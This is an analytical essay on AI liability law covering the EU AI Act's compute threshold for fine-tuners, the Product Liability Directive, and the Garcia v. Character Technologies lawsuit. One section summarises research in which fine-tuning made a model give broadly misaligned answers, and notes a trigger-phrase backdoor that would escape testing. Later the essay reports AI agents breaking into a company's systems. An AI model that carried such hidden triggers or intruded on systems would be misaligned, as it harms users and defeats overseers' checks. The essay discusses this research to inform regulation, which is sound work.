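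The Commission has planned guidelines on these questions. Its list, given in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and separate ones on substantial modification. In mid-2026 CERRE still described both as forthcoming. In August 2026 the Latvian central bank's web page *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act* covered four sets of Commission guidelines, none on either subject. The Commission appears not to have published either set by early December 2026, a year before the first high-risk duties apply.

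### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a firm that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the resulting model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

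For a model that took 3×10^25 operations to train, the threshold is

(1/3) × 3×10^25 = 1×10^25 operations.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) that the model processes. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5×10^11) × 10^13 = 3×10^25 operations. To reach one third of that, a fine-tuner would have to train the full model on about 3.3 trillion more tokens, while fine-tuning for a particular business purpose commonly uses millions.

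If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the Act's systemic-risk threshold for a model in that class, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. In this example the substitute is stricter, but it is still far more computation than most fine-tuners can carry out. A firm that exceeds the applicable limit takes on a provider's duties only for its modification. For example, it would add its new training data to the existing documentation.

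The criterion treats the amount of training as a sign of how much a model has changed, but it can be a very poor sign of how much the model's behaviour has changed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that praised the enslavement of humans by AI or recommended dangerous acts. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

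They also ran controls to find the cause. A model trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code with the requests rewritten so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. The effect was much weaker with only 500 distinct examples. It also appeared in some open-weight models, generally at lower rates than in GPT-4o.

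If the 6,000 examples in such an experiment averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 3 million tokens. Fine-tuning the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model on them would take 6 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^6) = 9×10^18 operations, about a millionth of the Commission's threshold. A fine-tuner could therefore change how a model behaves across many subjects without taking on any of a model provider's duties.

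The experiment does not show that this happens often. The researchers chose data in which every reply was harmful, while a normal business trains on examples it believes are good. The secure-code control also suggests that ordinary code data does not have this effect. Other parts of the Act may also apply. If the fine-tuned model goes into a hiring system, the system's provider must meet the high-risk requirements however little compute the fine-tuning took. Whether a change to a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification depends on its effect, so a small training run can qualify. The gap is widest for products outside the high-risk categories, such as a general coding assistant.

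There is still a good case for a simple threshold. A fine-tuner can usually estimate its compute before it starts, so it knows whether the duties will apply, and an inspector can check the figure against bills and records. A test based on behaviour would require somebody to decide which questions to ask and how many bad answers amount to a significant change, and two competent laboratories might disagree. It could also draw in thousands of small firms whose modifications are harmless, and make them reluctant to correct faults. CERRE similarly favours quantitative thresholds for high-risk systems where feasible, because they make the rules predictable, and warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage firms from improving their products.

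These arguments justify using a compute threshold to decide who must produce a model provider's full documentation, but they are a weaker reason to exempt everyone below it from any duty. The fine-tuner is the only firm certain to have both the original model and the altered one before release, so it is well placed to compare them. A modest duty would be to ask both models the same safety questions and pass the results to the integrator. That would probably have exposed the main effect in the experiment, which appeared on only eight questions.

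Betley and colleagues also trained a version that behaved badly almost only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. A fine-tuner who did not know the phrase could run the whole comparison and still find nothing wrong.

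## The EU Product Liability Directive: several firms answer to the victim in full

The patient who took ibuprofen with her warfarin would need liability law to recover her hospital costs, because none of the AI Act's duties would cover them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is the EU's new law on defective products. It lets a person injured by a defective product claim from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Firms that made a defective component are liable alongside the firm that assembled the product, and the patient can collect her whole loss from any one of them.

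The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December, which had left products launched on that day under neither the new directive nor the old one of 1985. An assistant launched earlier stays under the 1985 directive, whose definition of a product did not mention software. But the new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a software update or an AI system's continued learning can amount to a substantial modification. An assistant that went on sale in 2025 would therefore probably come under the new rules at its first major change.

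Each member state has to pass its own law to give a directive effect, and many are late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's client alert, counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven taking first steps and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany has since passed its bill. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the bill passed that week. German consumers can expect the rules on apps and AI systems to apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. In Austria, the government had put no bill before parliament by 4 December, as Januschewsky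 (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

In a state that has not written the Directive into national law, a patient generally cannot enforce it against a private company. She can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive, as far as that law's wording allows, or sue the state for failing to act.

### Whom the victim can sue

The Directive lists the firms that answer for a defective product. The first three in the table are liable in their own right, and several of them can be liable at once. The others are listed mainly so that a victim doesn't have to pursue a company on another continent or one she can't find.

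| Firm | When it is liable | In the clinic's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The product is defective, including because of a component it built in or agreed to | The integrator |
| Component manufacturer | Its component was defective and made the product defective | The foundation developer; usually the fine-tuner |
| Substantial modifier | It changed the product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplied it or put it into service | A clinic that rebuilt the assistant to give medical advice |
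| Importer and authorised representative | The manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU | The EU representative of an American developer |
| Fulfilment service provider | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and there is no importer or representative in it | Probably nobody |
| Distributor | The victim cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request | Possibly the clinic |
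| Online marketplace | As for a distributor, if an average consumer would think the product came from the platform or a trader under its control | Possibly an app store |

Under the European Union's directive, "manufacturer" includes a firm that has others make a product and sells it under its own name. The preamble explains that such a firm gives the impression of taking part in production "or of assuming responsibility for it", which is close to the wording of outcome-based accountability. Unlike under the AI Act's rebranding rule, a contract between two firms does not change what the patient can claim from either.

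A distributor can be liable for a defect it had no control over, but it can escape liability by naming its supplier when the victim asks. If the patient asks the clinic who supplied the assistant, the clinic only has to name the integrator, which she can then sue or question in turn. Nobody has to know the whole chain, so the rule works even where the accountability horizon is short. It also penalises a distributor that buys software from a supplier it can't identify. It is open to argument whether the clinic is a distributor, but a clinic that offers patients a chat assistant on its website seems to fit the Directive's definition, which covers any commercial supply of a product for use, even free of charge. If the assistant carries only the clinic's name, the patient could try to sue the clinic as its manufacturer.

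Some of the list suits physical goods better than software. A fulfilment service provider does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and supplying a model from American servers requires none of these. The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate. The Product Liability Directive defines an authorised representative in similar terms, so the patient could probably sue that representative over a defective model.

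These rules make it very likely that a victim can find someone legally answerable, but they don't ensure that the firm can pay. The Directive does not require firms to carry insurance. If every liable firm is insolvent, member states may compensate victims from a fund, "preferably not funded by public revenue", but they don't have to create one.

### What makes an AI product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, given the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, so a line under the chat window advising patients to consult a doctor would help the integrator only a little. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that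 designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The patient therefore doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen this particular reply, which was the difficulty with a negligence claim.

She must still show a defect, and one wrong answer may not be enough. No assistant answers every question correctly, and the Directive does not set an acceptable rate of error. An assistant for patients that regularly approved well-known dangerous drug combinations would very likely count as defective, but one that did so once in a million conversations might not. Courts will have to decide what rate is acceptable, and none has yet heard a case under the new rules.

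The integrator might also argue that the reply was information, which according to the preamble is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a newspaper health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader was hurt, and the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. That case is close to one about a chatbot's advice on painkillers. A good answer is that the newspaper merely carried a text that a person had written, whereas the assistant's reply is what the software does when it runs, and the preamble states that software can cause damage "through its execution". If a court accepted the integrator's argument, most harm from chatbots would fall outside the Directive, which would be odd in a law whose preamble gives AI as a reason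 for the reform.

### Responsibility lasts as long as control

Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who builds his own software with the coding agent Claude Code, compares the seller of an app under the new rules to the maker of a kettle. The comparison is accurate on the day of sale. After that, the kettle maker no longer controls the kettle, and a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. A software firm often keeps control of its product for years, so the Directive uses the concept of "manufacturer's control" to extend the firm's liability beyond the sale.

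A manufacturer has control in either of two situations:

- it carries out, authorises or consents to the integration or supply of a component (including an update), or to a modification of the product;
- it is able to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else.

A manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the product was still within its control and the cause was the product's software, an update, a related digital service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety. The preamble gives the example of a smart television advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable alongside the app's, even though the defect arose after the television was sold.

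This makes a firm's capacity to act relevant under strict liability. The firm still pays without proof of carelessness, but how long it answers for new defects depends on how long it can do something about them. The second situation depends only on ability, so a developer that could have corrected its model in March and chose not to is in the same position as one that tried and failed. According to the preamble, the Directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. But a firm that can still update its product and leaves it unsafe loses one of its best defences, which gives it much the same incentive as a duty would.

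The limits of consent are less clear. A manufacturer does not consent to a third party's component merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. This protects a foundation developer whose model anyone can plug into other software, but may not protect one that has signed a contract with the integrator for that purpose.

A rule that ties liability to control also gives firms a reason to give up control. A developer that publishes its model's weights and stops maintaining the model can blame later defects on others more easily than a competitor can if it runs its model on its own servers and keeps correcting it. The competitor is plainly the better firm to have in the supply chain. This incentive is probably weak for now, because much of the money is in hosting and publishing the weights doesn't excuse a defect present at release.

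### Proving the case, and the defences

The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. The Directive gives her help in two stages.

The first is disclosure. Once the victim has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. The court can also require the firm to present technical material in an understandable form, and the preamble extends disclosure to documents the firm has to compile specially. This is a large change for some countries. Reed Smith reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the requirement goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

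The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the integrator, she may never see the foundation developer's test results, which is a practical reason to sue both.

The second stage consists of presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- **Defect:** the court presumes one if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction.
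- **Causation:** the court presumes the link if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- **Either or both:** the court presumes what the claimant cannot prove if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that it is likely.

The preamble gives as examples of complexity machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant need not explain what makes the system hard to understand. Finland and Sweden have drafted this presumption in less demanding terms than the Directive's "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith doubts whether they may do so, because states generally cannot adopt rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive's.

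The presumption about safety rules connects the Directive to the AI Act. If an integrator sells a high-risk system without the risk management or logging that the Act requires, a claimant can use the breach to establish a defect. The high-risk duties have been postponed, however, and victims cannot rely on a breach of them until they apply. Other safety laws, such as the one on medical devices, already apply.

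A firm has several defences, which it must prove, and two are specific to the supply chain. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A firm that modifies a product is not liable if the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. The AI Act is stricter on this second point, because a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for the whole system.

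Any manufacturer can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the firm itself knew, so a developer gains nothing by neglecting to test its model. If a firm keeps control of its product after release, later knowledge counts too, and the firm has to keep up with research. Betley and colleagues have published experiments showing that narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so a fine-tuner could hardly argue today that nobody could have discovered this effect. States may withhold the defence under certain conditions. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

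The victim has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a firm that can be held liable. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### One bad reply, three possible faults

Suppose the patient sues the integrator, the fine-tuner and the foundation developer over the same reply about ibuprofen. Any of the three could have introduced the fault, but she can recover from the integrator just by proving that the assistant was defective, because the integrator is also liable for defective components it built into the assistant. Whether the other two are liable as well depends on where the fault arose.

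In the first variant, the original model already gave the wrong answer. The foundation developer is liable as a component manufacturer if the model was defective. It can argue that nobody is entitled to expect safe medical advice from a general text model, or it can blame the design of the assistant, since the integrator let it answer questions about drugs without a pharmacist or filter to check the answers. If the fine-tuner sold the integrator a finished medical model, it is probably the manufacturer of a component that was defective on delivery, even though it inherited the defect. If the court treats it as a modifier instead, it has to prove that its work did not affect the faulty part. This would be hard, because a neural network has no separate part for drug interactions, and the training on medical writing was supposed to affect those answers.

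In the second, the original model answered correctly and fine-tuning introduced the error. The fine-tuner is liable, and the foundation developer can try to show that the defect probably did not exist when it released its model. This should be fairly easy if the developer has kept a copy of the original, because it can test that copy with the patient's question.

But the developer loses this defence if the fine-tuning took place within its control, and control includes consenting to a modification. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers has surely consented. On a literal reading, a developer that publishes its weights under a licence permitting changes has also consented, and could be liable for the mistakes of thousands of fine-tuners it has never heard of. The directive does not settle whether general permission to modify a model counts as consent to any particular modification,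 so a court could avoid that result by holding that it does not.

In the third variant, the assistant was safe until the foundation developer replaced the model on its servers with a newer version. The developer controlled the update, so it cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect is new. The integrator is very likely liable too if its contract allows for updates, because it then consented to them. Even an integrator that received no warning chose a model that someone else could change, and it could have tested the assistant regularly or asked for a fixed version. The fine-tuner is in the best position if the update replaced its work entirely. The AI Act is awkward to apply to a silent update because it is built around a single provider, whereas the Directive makes both the developer and the integrator liable to the patient.

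### Which firm bears the loss in the end

Liability is joint and several, so the patient can sue any one of the liable firms for her whole loss. That firm cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that a third party also contributed, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the software or a nurse who overlooked an alert. A court can reduce her compensation only if she, or someone she is responsible for, was also at fault.

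The firm that pays can then seek contributions from the others that are liable. The Directive leaves the rules for dividing the loss to national law, so a German and a Spanish court could divide the same loss differently. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, which concentrates on American law, proposes grading each firm's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the result was. Such grading could help divide the loss among the firms, but it would be a poor basis for the patient's own claim, and the Directive leaves the question of shares to the firms. The Directive also moves the risk that one of them is insolvent from the patient to the firms that can pay.

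No contract can limit or exclude liability to the victim, and national law cannot cap it. But the Directive explicitly allows an integrator to waive, by contract, its right of recourse against the maker of a defective software component, if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Under EU definitions, this means fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, counting linked companies. The waiver is meant to let small software firms innovate without being ruined by a large customer's accident. The protection is incomplete because the victim can still sue the small firm directly.

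The Directive does not forbid larger suppliers from negotiating similar terms, and national law determines whether those terms are enforceable. A foundation model developer with strong bargaining power may therefore be fully liable to the patient and still pass the cost to an integrator that had no real choice about the contract.

### The complaint from upstream suppliers

Strict liability is easier to accept when a firm knows what its product is for. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that strict liability for those who deploy AI agents, without infrastructure to help them manage and insure the risk, will impede the use of agents because the risk is so large. A foundation developer could object more strongly, since an insurer would find it hard to price the risk of thousands of uses that the developer did not choose and cannot see.

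The Directive protects the developer mainly through the component defence. If an integrator takes a sound general model and designs a dangerous product around it, the defect is attributable to the product's design and the developer owes the patient nothing. (American law has a comparable doctrine for component suppliers.) The test for defects also refers to reasonably foreseeable use, so a use too eccentric to foresee would not make the model defective.

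This seems a sufficient reply to the complaint about unforeseeable uses, but most uses are foreseeable. People ask general chatbots about their medicines every day, and a developer can hardly claim that it could not foresee a customer selling to clinics. A ban on medical use in the developer's terms could not bind the patient, although it would support the argument that the integrator's design was to blame.

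The defence has two weaknesses for the developer. The developer must prove that the integrator's design was responsible, but the evidence is likely to be in the integrator's files, which the developer may have no right to see. The Directive also leaves open what happens when both firms contributed to the defect, as when a model is poor at drug interactions and the integrator adds no filter. A court could attribute such a defect to the integrator's design and release the developer, or decide that a flawed model remains a flawed component whatever product it is used in. The second reading fits better with the aim of letting victims claim from both firms, and it would keep some pressure on the developer, the only firm that can correct the model for every customer at once.

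### Losses and victims the Directive leaves out

The Directive entitles only natural persons to compensation, and only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used solely for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Within these categories, the rules are more generous than before. For example, Januschewsky notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage has gone.

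Pure financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the Directive. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV filter gets nothing under it, and neither does a company whose database an AI agent deletes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that firms selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses of its AI agent. Many of the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring and education, mainly threaten these excluded harms. EU law imposes its strictest preventive duties on such uses without matching strict liability, so victims depend on national rules about fault and contract or on discrimination and data protection law.

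The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that posts a model for anyone to use and change is not liable for it, but an integrator that builds the model into a commercial product is. Supplying software for a price makes the activity commercial, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away its model's weights and earns money from hosting or support. Under the preamble, publishing on an open repository can occur in the course of a commercial activity, and a court might well find that this company's did.

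In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law to fill some of these gaps, an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. This would have helped the rejected job applicant, who must now rely on national law alone to obtain that evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

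The dispute has since revived. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

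Neither argument fully addresses the problem. The Product Liability Directive already treats an AI product that injures someone much as it treats an exploding charger, while the AI Act provides no compensation. The better case for a new law rests on what the Directive omits, including the testing and development of AI, which van Sparrentak's proposal would cover.

Testing has become a practical concern since OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with agents have intensified the argument over who is responsible for harm before commercial release, and discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament. The Directive would be little use to the victims of such incidents. A company cannot claim under it,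 and if an escaped agent destroyed a private person's files, the developer could defend itself by proving that it had never placed the system on the market or put it into service. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

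## Character.AI and Google: can the supplier of the underlying technology be liable?

The EU's directive makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the firm that assembled the product. The United States has no such statute for AI, so judges must apply state tort law, most of which developed around physical goods. The best-known attempt to use that law against an upstream AI supplier is the lawsuit Megan Garcia of Florida filed in October 2024 against the chatbot company Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the company's app had caused her son's death and that Google had supplied the technology behind it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months later.

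### What Garcia alleged

The most informative document in the case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a May order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on the defendants' motions to dismiss. A judge decides such a motion before anyone has produced evidence, by assuming that the facts in the complaint are true and asking whether they could plausibly support a legal claim. The account of Google's role below is therefore Garcia's, and Google denies the most important parts of it.

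The app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to the complaint, he came to depend on it, withdrew from his usual activities, and had romantic and sexual conversations with some of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of them.

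Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a language model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November to set up Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underlying their app. From May 2023 Google Cloud supplied the company with specialised chips to run its model in exchange for a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. As part of the deal, Google rehired the founders and several other key employees.

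These firms don't fit the usual roles well. Character Technologies was both foundation developer and integrator. Garcia claims that Google was the original developer, then a supplier of computing and a lender, and finally a licensee. But TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reports that Google described its link to the company as a licensing agreement and denied holding any stake.

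### When the app counts as a product

Strict liability in Florida applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. American courts also generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products, and the order cites failed lawsuits over violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons. However, in a Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of the taxi app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not its ideas.

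Judge Anne Conway took the same approach. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects.

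This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. A character that stutters to seem nervous reflects a design choice, but the stutter consists entirely of words. The patient on warfarin would face the same difficulty in an American court, since the reply about ibuprofen is also only words. Her lawyer would do better to challenge the integrator's choices to omit a filter and to let the assistant answer questions about medicines. A similar claim against the foundation developer is harder to frame, because the developer mainly contributes the ability to produce the words.

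### Why the claims against Google survived

For suppliers further up the chain, many American courts look to section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published it in 1998 as a summary of the law. It makes the supplier of a component liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

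- the component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm;
- the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

In the second situation the supplier can be liable even if its component was perfectly sound.

Judge Conway reasoned that if the founders had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public, Google would not have supplied a component. She cited a case in which generic drug makers had copied brand-name companies' labels, and the court held that the brand-name companies had not supplied a component of the generic drug. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. To show substantial participation, Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without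 Google's chips, and the judge found this degree of involvement sufficient for the claim to proceed. Garcia identified the defect as the model's human-like character, which she said led her son to give its words too much meaning.

The reasoning about chips is the weakest part of the order. A supplier can provide something indispensable without having any say in the product's design, as an electricity company does. The judge contrasted Google with a firm that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. Another court had found that the firm did not substantially participate in integrating the seats into the cars. On the face of it, the seat maker had more to do with design than a firm that rents out computing power. Garcia's allegation about intellectual property was stronger, but it depended on evidence that no court heard, such as what the founders took with them when they left Google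 and whether Google agreed to it.

The legal news service Law360 reported both sides' responses to the ruling in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A Google spokesperson denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying digital infrastructure.

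Garcia's other main claim was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This requires that someone else committed a wrong and that the defendant actually knew of it and substantially assisted it. Carelessness or recklessness about the wrong is not enough. The judge found that Google's internal reports on LaMDA's dangers, if they were as Garcia described, could support an inference that Google knew the company was distributing a defective product. On assistance, she distinguished the case from a 2023 Supreme Court decision that Twitter had not aided the terrorist group ISIS by offering it the same service as everyone else, because Google's cloud services went only to sophisticated customers and Google had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. By that reasoning, a foundation developer is probably safe from such a claim if it sells standard access on standard terms,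 but more exposed if it negotiates a tailored arrangement.

Unfortunately, the knowledge requirement makes a developer that has studied the risks easier to sue than one that hasn't. Google's refusal to release LaMDA in 2021 looks like the caution one would want from a foundation developer, yet the research behind that decision became part of the case against the company. Knowing the risks of one model is also quite different from knowing that another company's app was defective, and a trial would have tested whether the second could be inferred from the first.

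The order comes closest to capacity-based accountability in its analysis of negligence. Florida law imposes a duty of care on those who create a foreseeable risk of harm, if they are in a position to control it. The judge held that the defendants met this condition by releasing Character.AI to the public. However, she treated them as a group, even though Google had not released the app, so the order does not address which firm in the chain has to take care.

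Garcia also claimed that Google had been unjustly enriched. The judge held that a benefit that came directly from Sewell, such as his own data, could support this claim, but an indirect benefit, such as access to models trained on users' data, could not.

The order dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. It left open whether a chatbot's output is speech that the First Amendment protects, and whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders. It did not address Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It also did not decide whether Google's technology was itself defective, because it relied on Google's alleged participation in the integration. Garcia filed a new complaint in July 2025 with more detail about how Google aided the company, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US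 complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). The settlement came before any court ruled on the evidence, and other courts are free to disagree with the order.

### Selling access and helping with the design

In the clinic case, suppose first that the foundation developer only sells access to its model. It publishes documentation, charges by usage, and has never heard of the integrator's product. It could still be liable if the model was defective when supplied. In many states the patient would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, perhaps a competitor's model of similar cost that gets the same drug interactions right. The developer would reply that a general component is not defective just because it is unsuitable for one buyer's purpose. For example, a manufacturer of electric motors is not liable for a crane whose designer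 chose too weak a motor. This reply is good if the developer sold a general text model, but poor if it advertised the model for medical use.

This developer would almost certainly escape the second limb of the rule. It took no part in the design, and the Restatement's commentary adds that technical advice about a component does not by itself amount to substantial participation. Answering the integrator's questions about the software would therefore be safe. (The order in *Garcia* makes this slightly less certain, since it gave so much weight to computing services.)

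Now suppose the developer sends engineers to help the integrator choose which version of the model to use, write the instructions that accompany each patient's question, and decide that a pharmacist need not check the answers. The first limb still applies to the developer in the same way. But the developer can now also be liable under the second, even if nobody can find a fault in the model, because it helped make the decision that made the assistant dangerous and had a real opportunity to prevent the harm.

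A developer that reviews a customer's design for safety and suggests a filter falls between these two cases. The more it contributes to the design, the greater its legal exposure, so a cautious legal department might advise it to contribute nothing, which would be bad for the patient. Courts could largely avoid this result by asking who made the decision that caused the danger and by protecting a developer whose advice the customer rejected, a reading the rule allows but does not require.

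### A responsible firm that cannot pay

On 7 January 2026, Google and Character Technologies disclosed in federal court that they had agreed to settle several suits over harm to young users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to a report listed on Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* page. Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports five cases, in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are confidential, so outsiders don't know how much each company paid, or whether Google settled because it feared losing or wanted the publicity to end.

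Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application that blames high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. A firm can become judgment-proof without facing ruinous damages if it runs out of money before the claims against it are decided.

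Character.AI is selling nearly everything it has. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would take over the app, the brand and the models for a little over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney would pay $20 million for a package that includes a permanent licence to some of the intellectual property. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid at $24.7 million. The court had approved neither sale by 5 December and was due to hear arguments on 7 and 8 December.

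Even this money is uncertain. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the company may have built its models from data it had no right to use, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether this is true. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have also raised concerns. The company has responded in part by excluding the accounts and data of users under 18 from the sale. If the court went further and withheld the models from the sale, it would protect users' privacy but leave less money for creditors, including any users with injury claims.

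People with unsettled claims are in a weak position. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and injured people usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The company is also seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). To the extent the court agrees, the buyer will get a working chatbot business without the old claims against it.

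Suppose a bankrupt company owes twenty families $10 million each for proven losses and owes other creditors $50 million, with $40 million left to divide in proportion to what each is owed. The claims total $250 million, so each creditor receives 16 cents on the dollar and each family gets $1.6 million. If a solvent supplier were jointly and severally liable, every family could collect the full $10 million from it. But Florida abolished that form of liability for most such claims in 2006, and each defendant now generally pays only its own share. If a jury assigned 30 per cent of the fault to the supplier and the rest to the bankrupt company, each family would get $3 million from the supplier and about $1.5 million from the company, leaving more than half of its loss uncovered.

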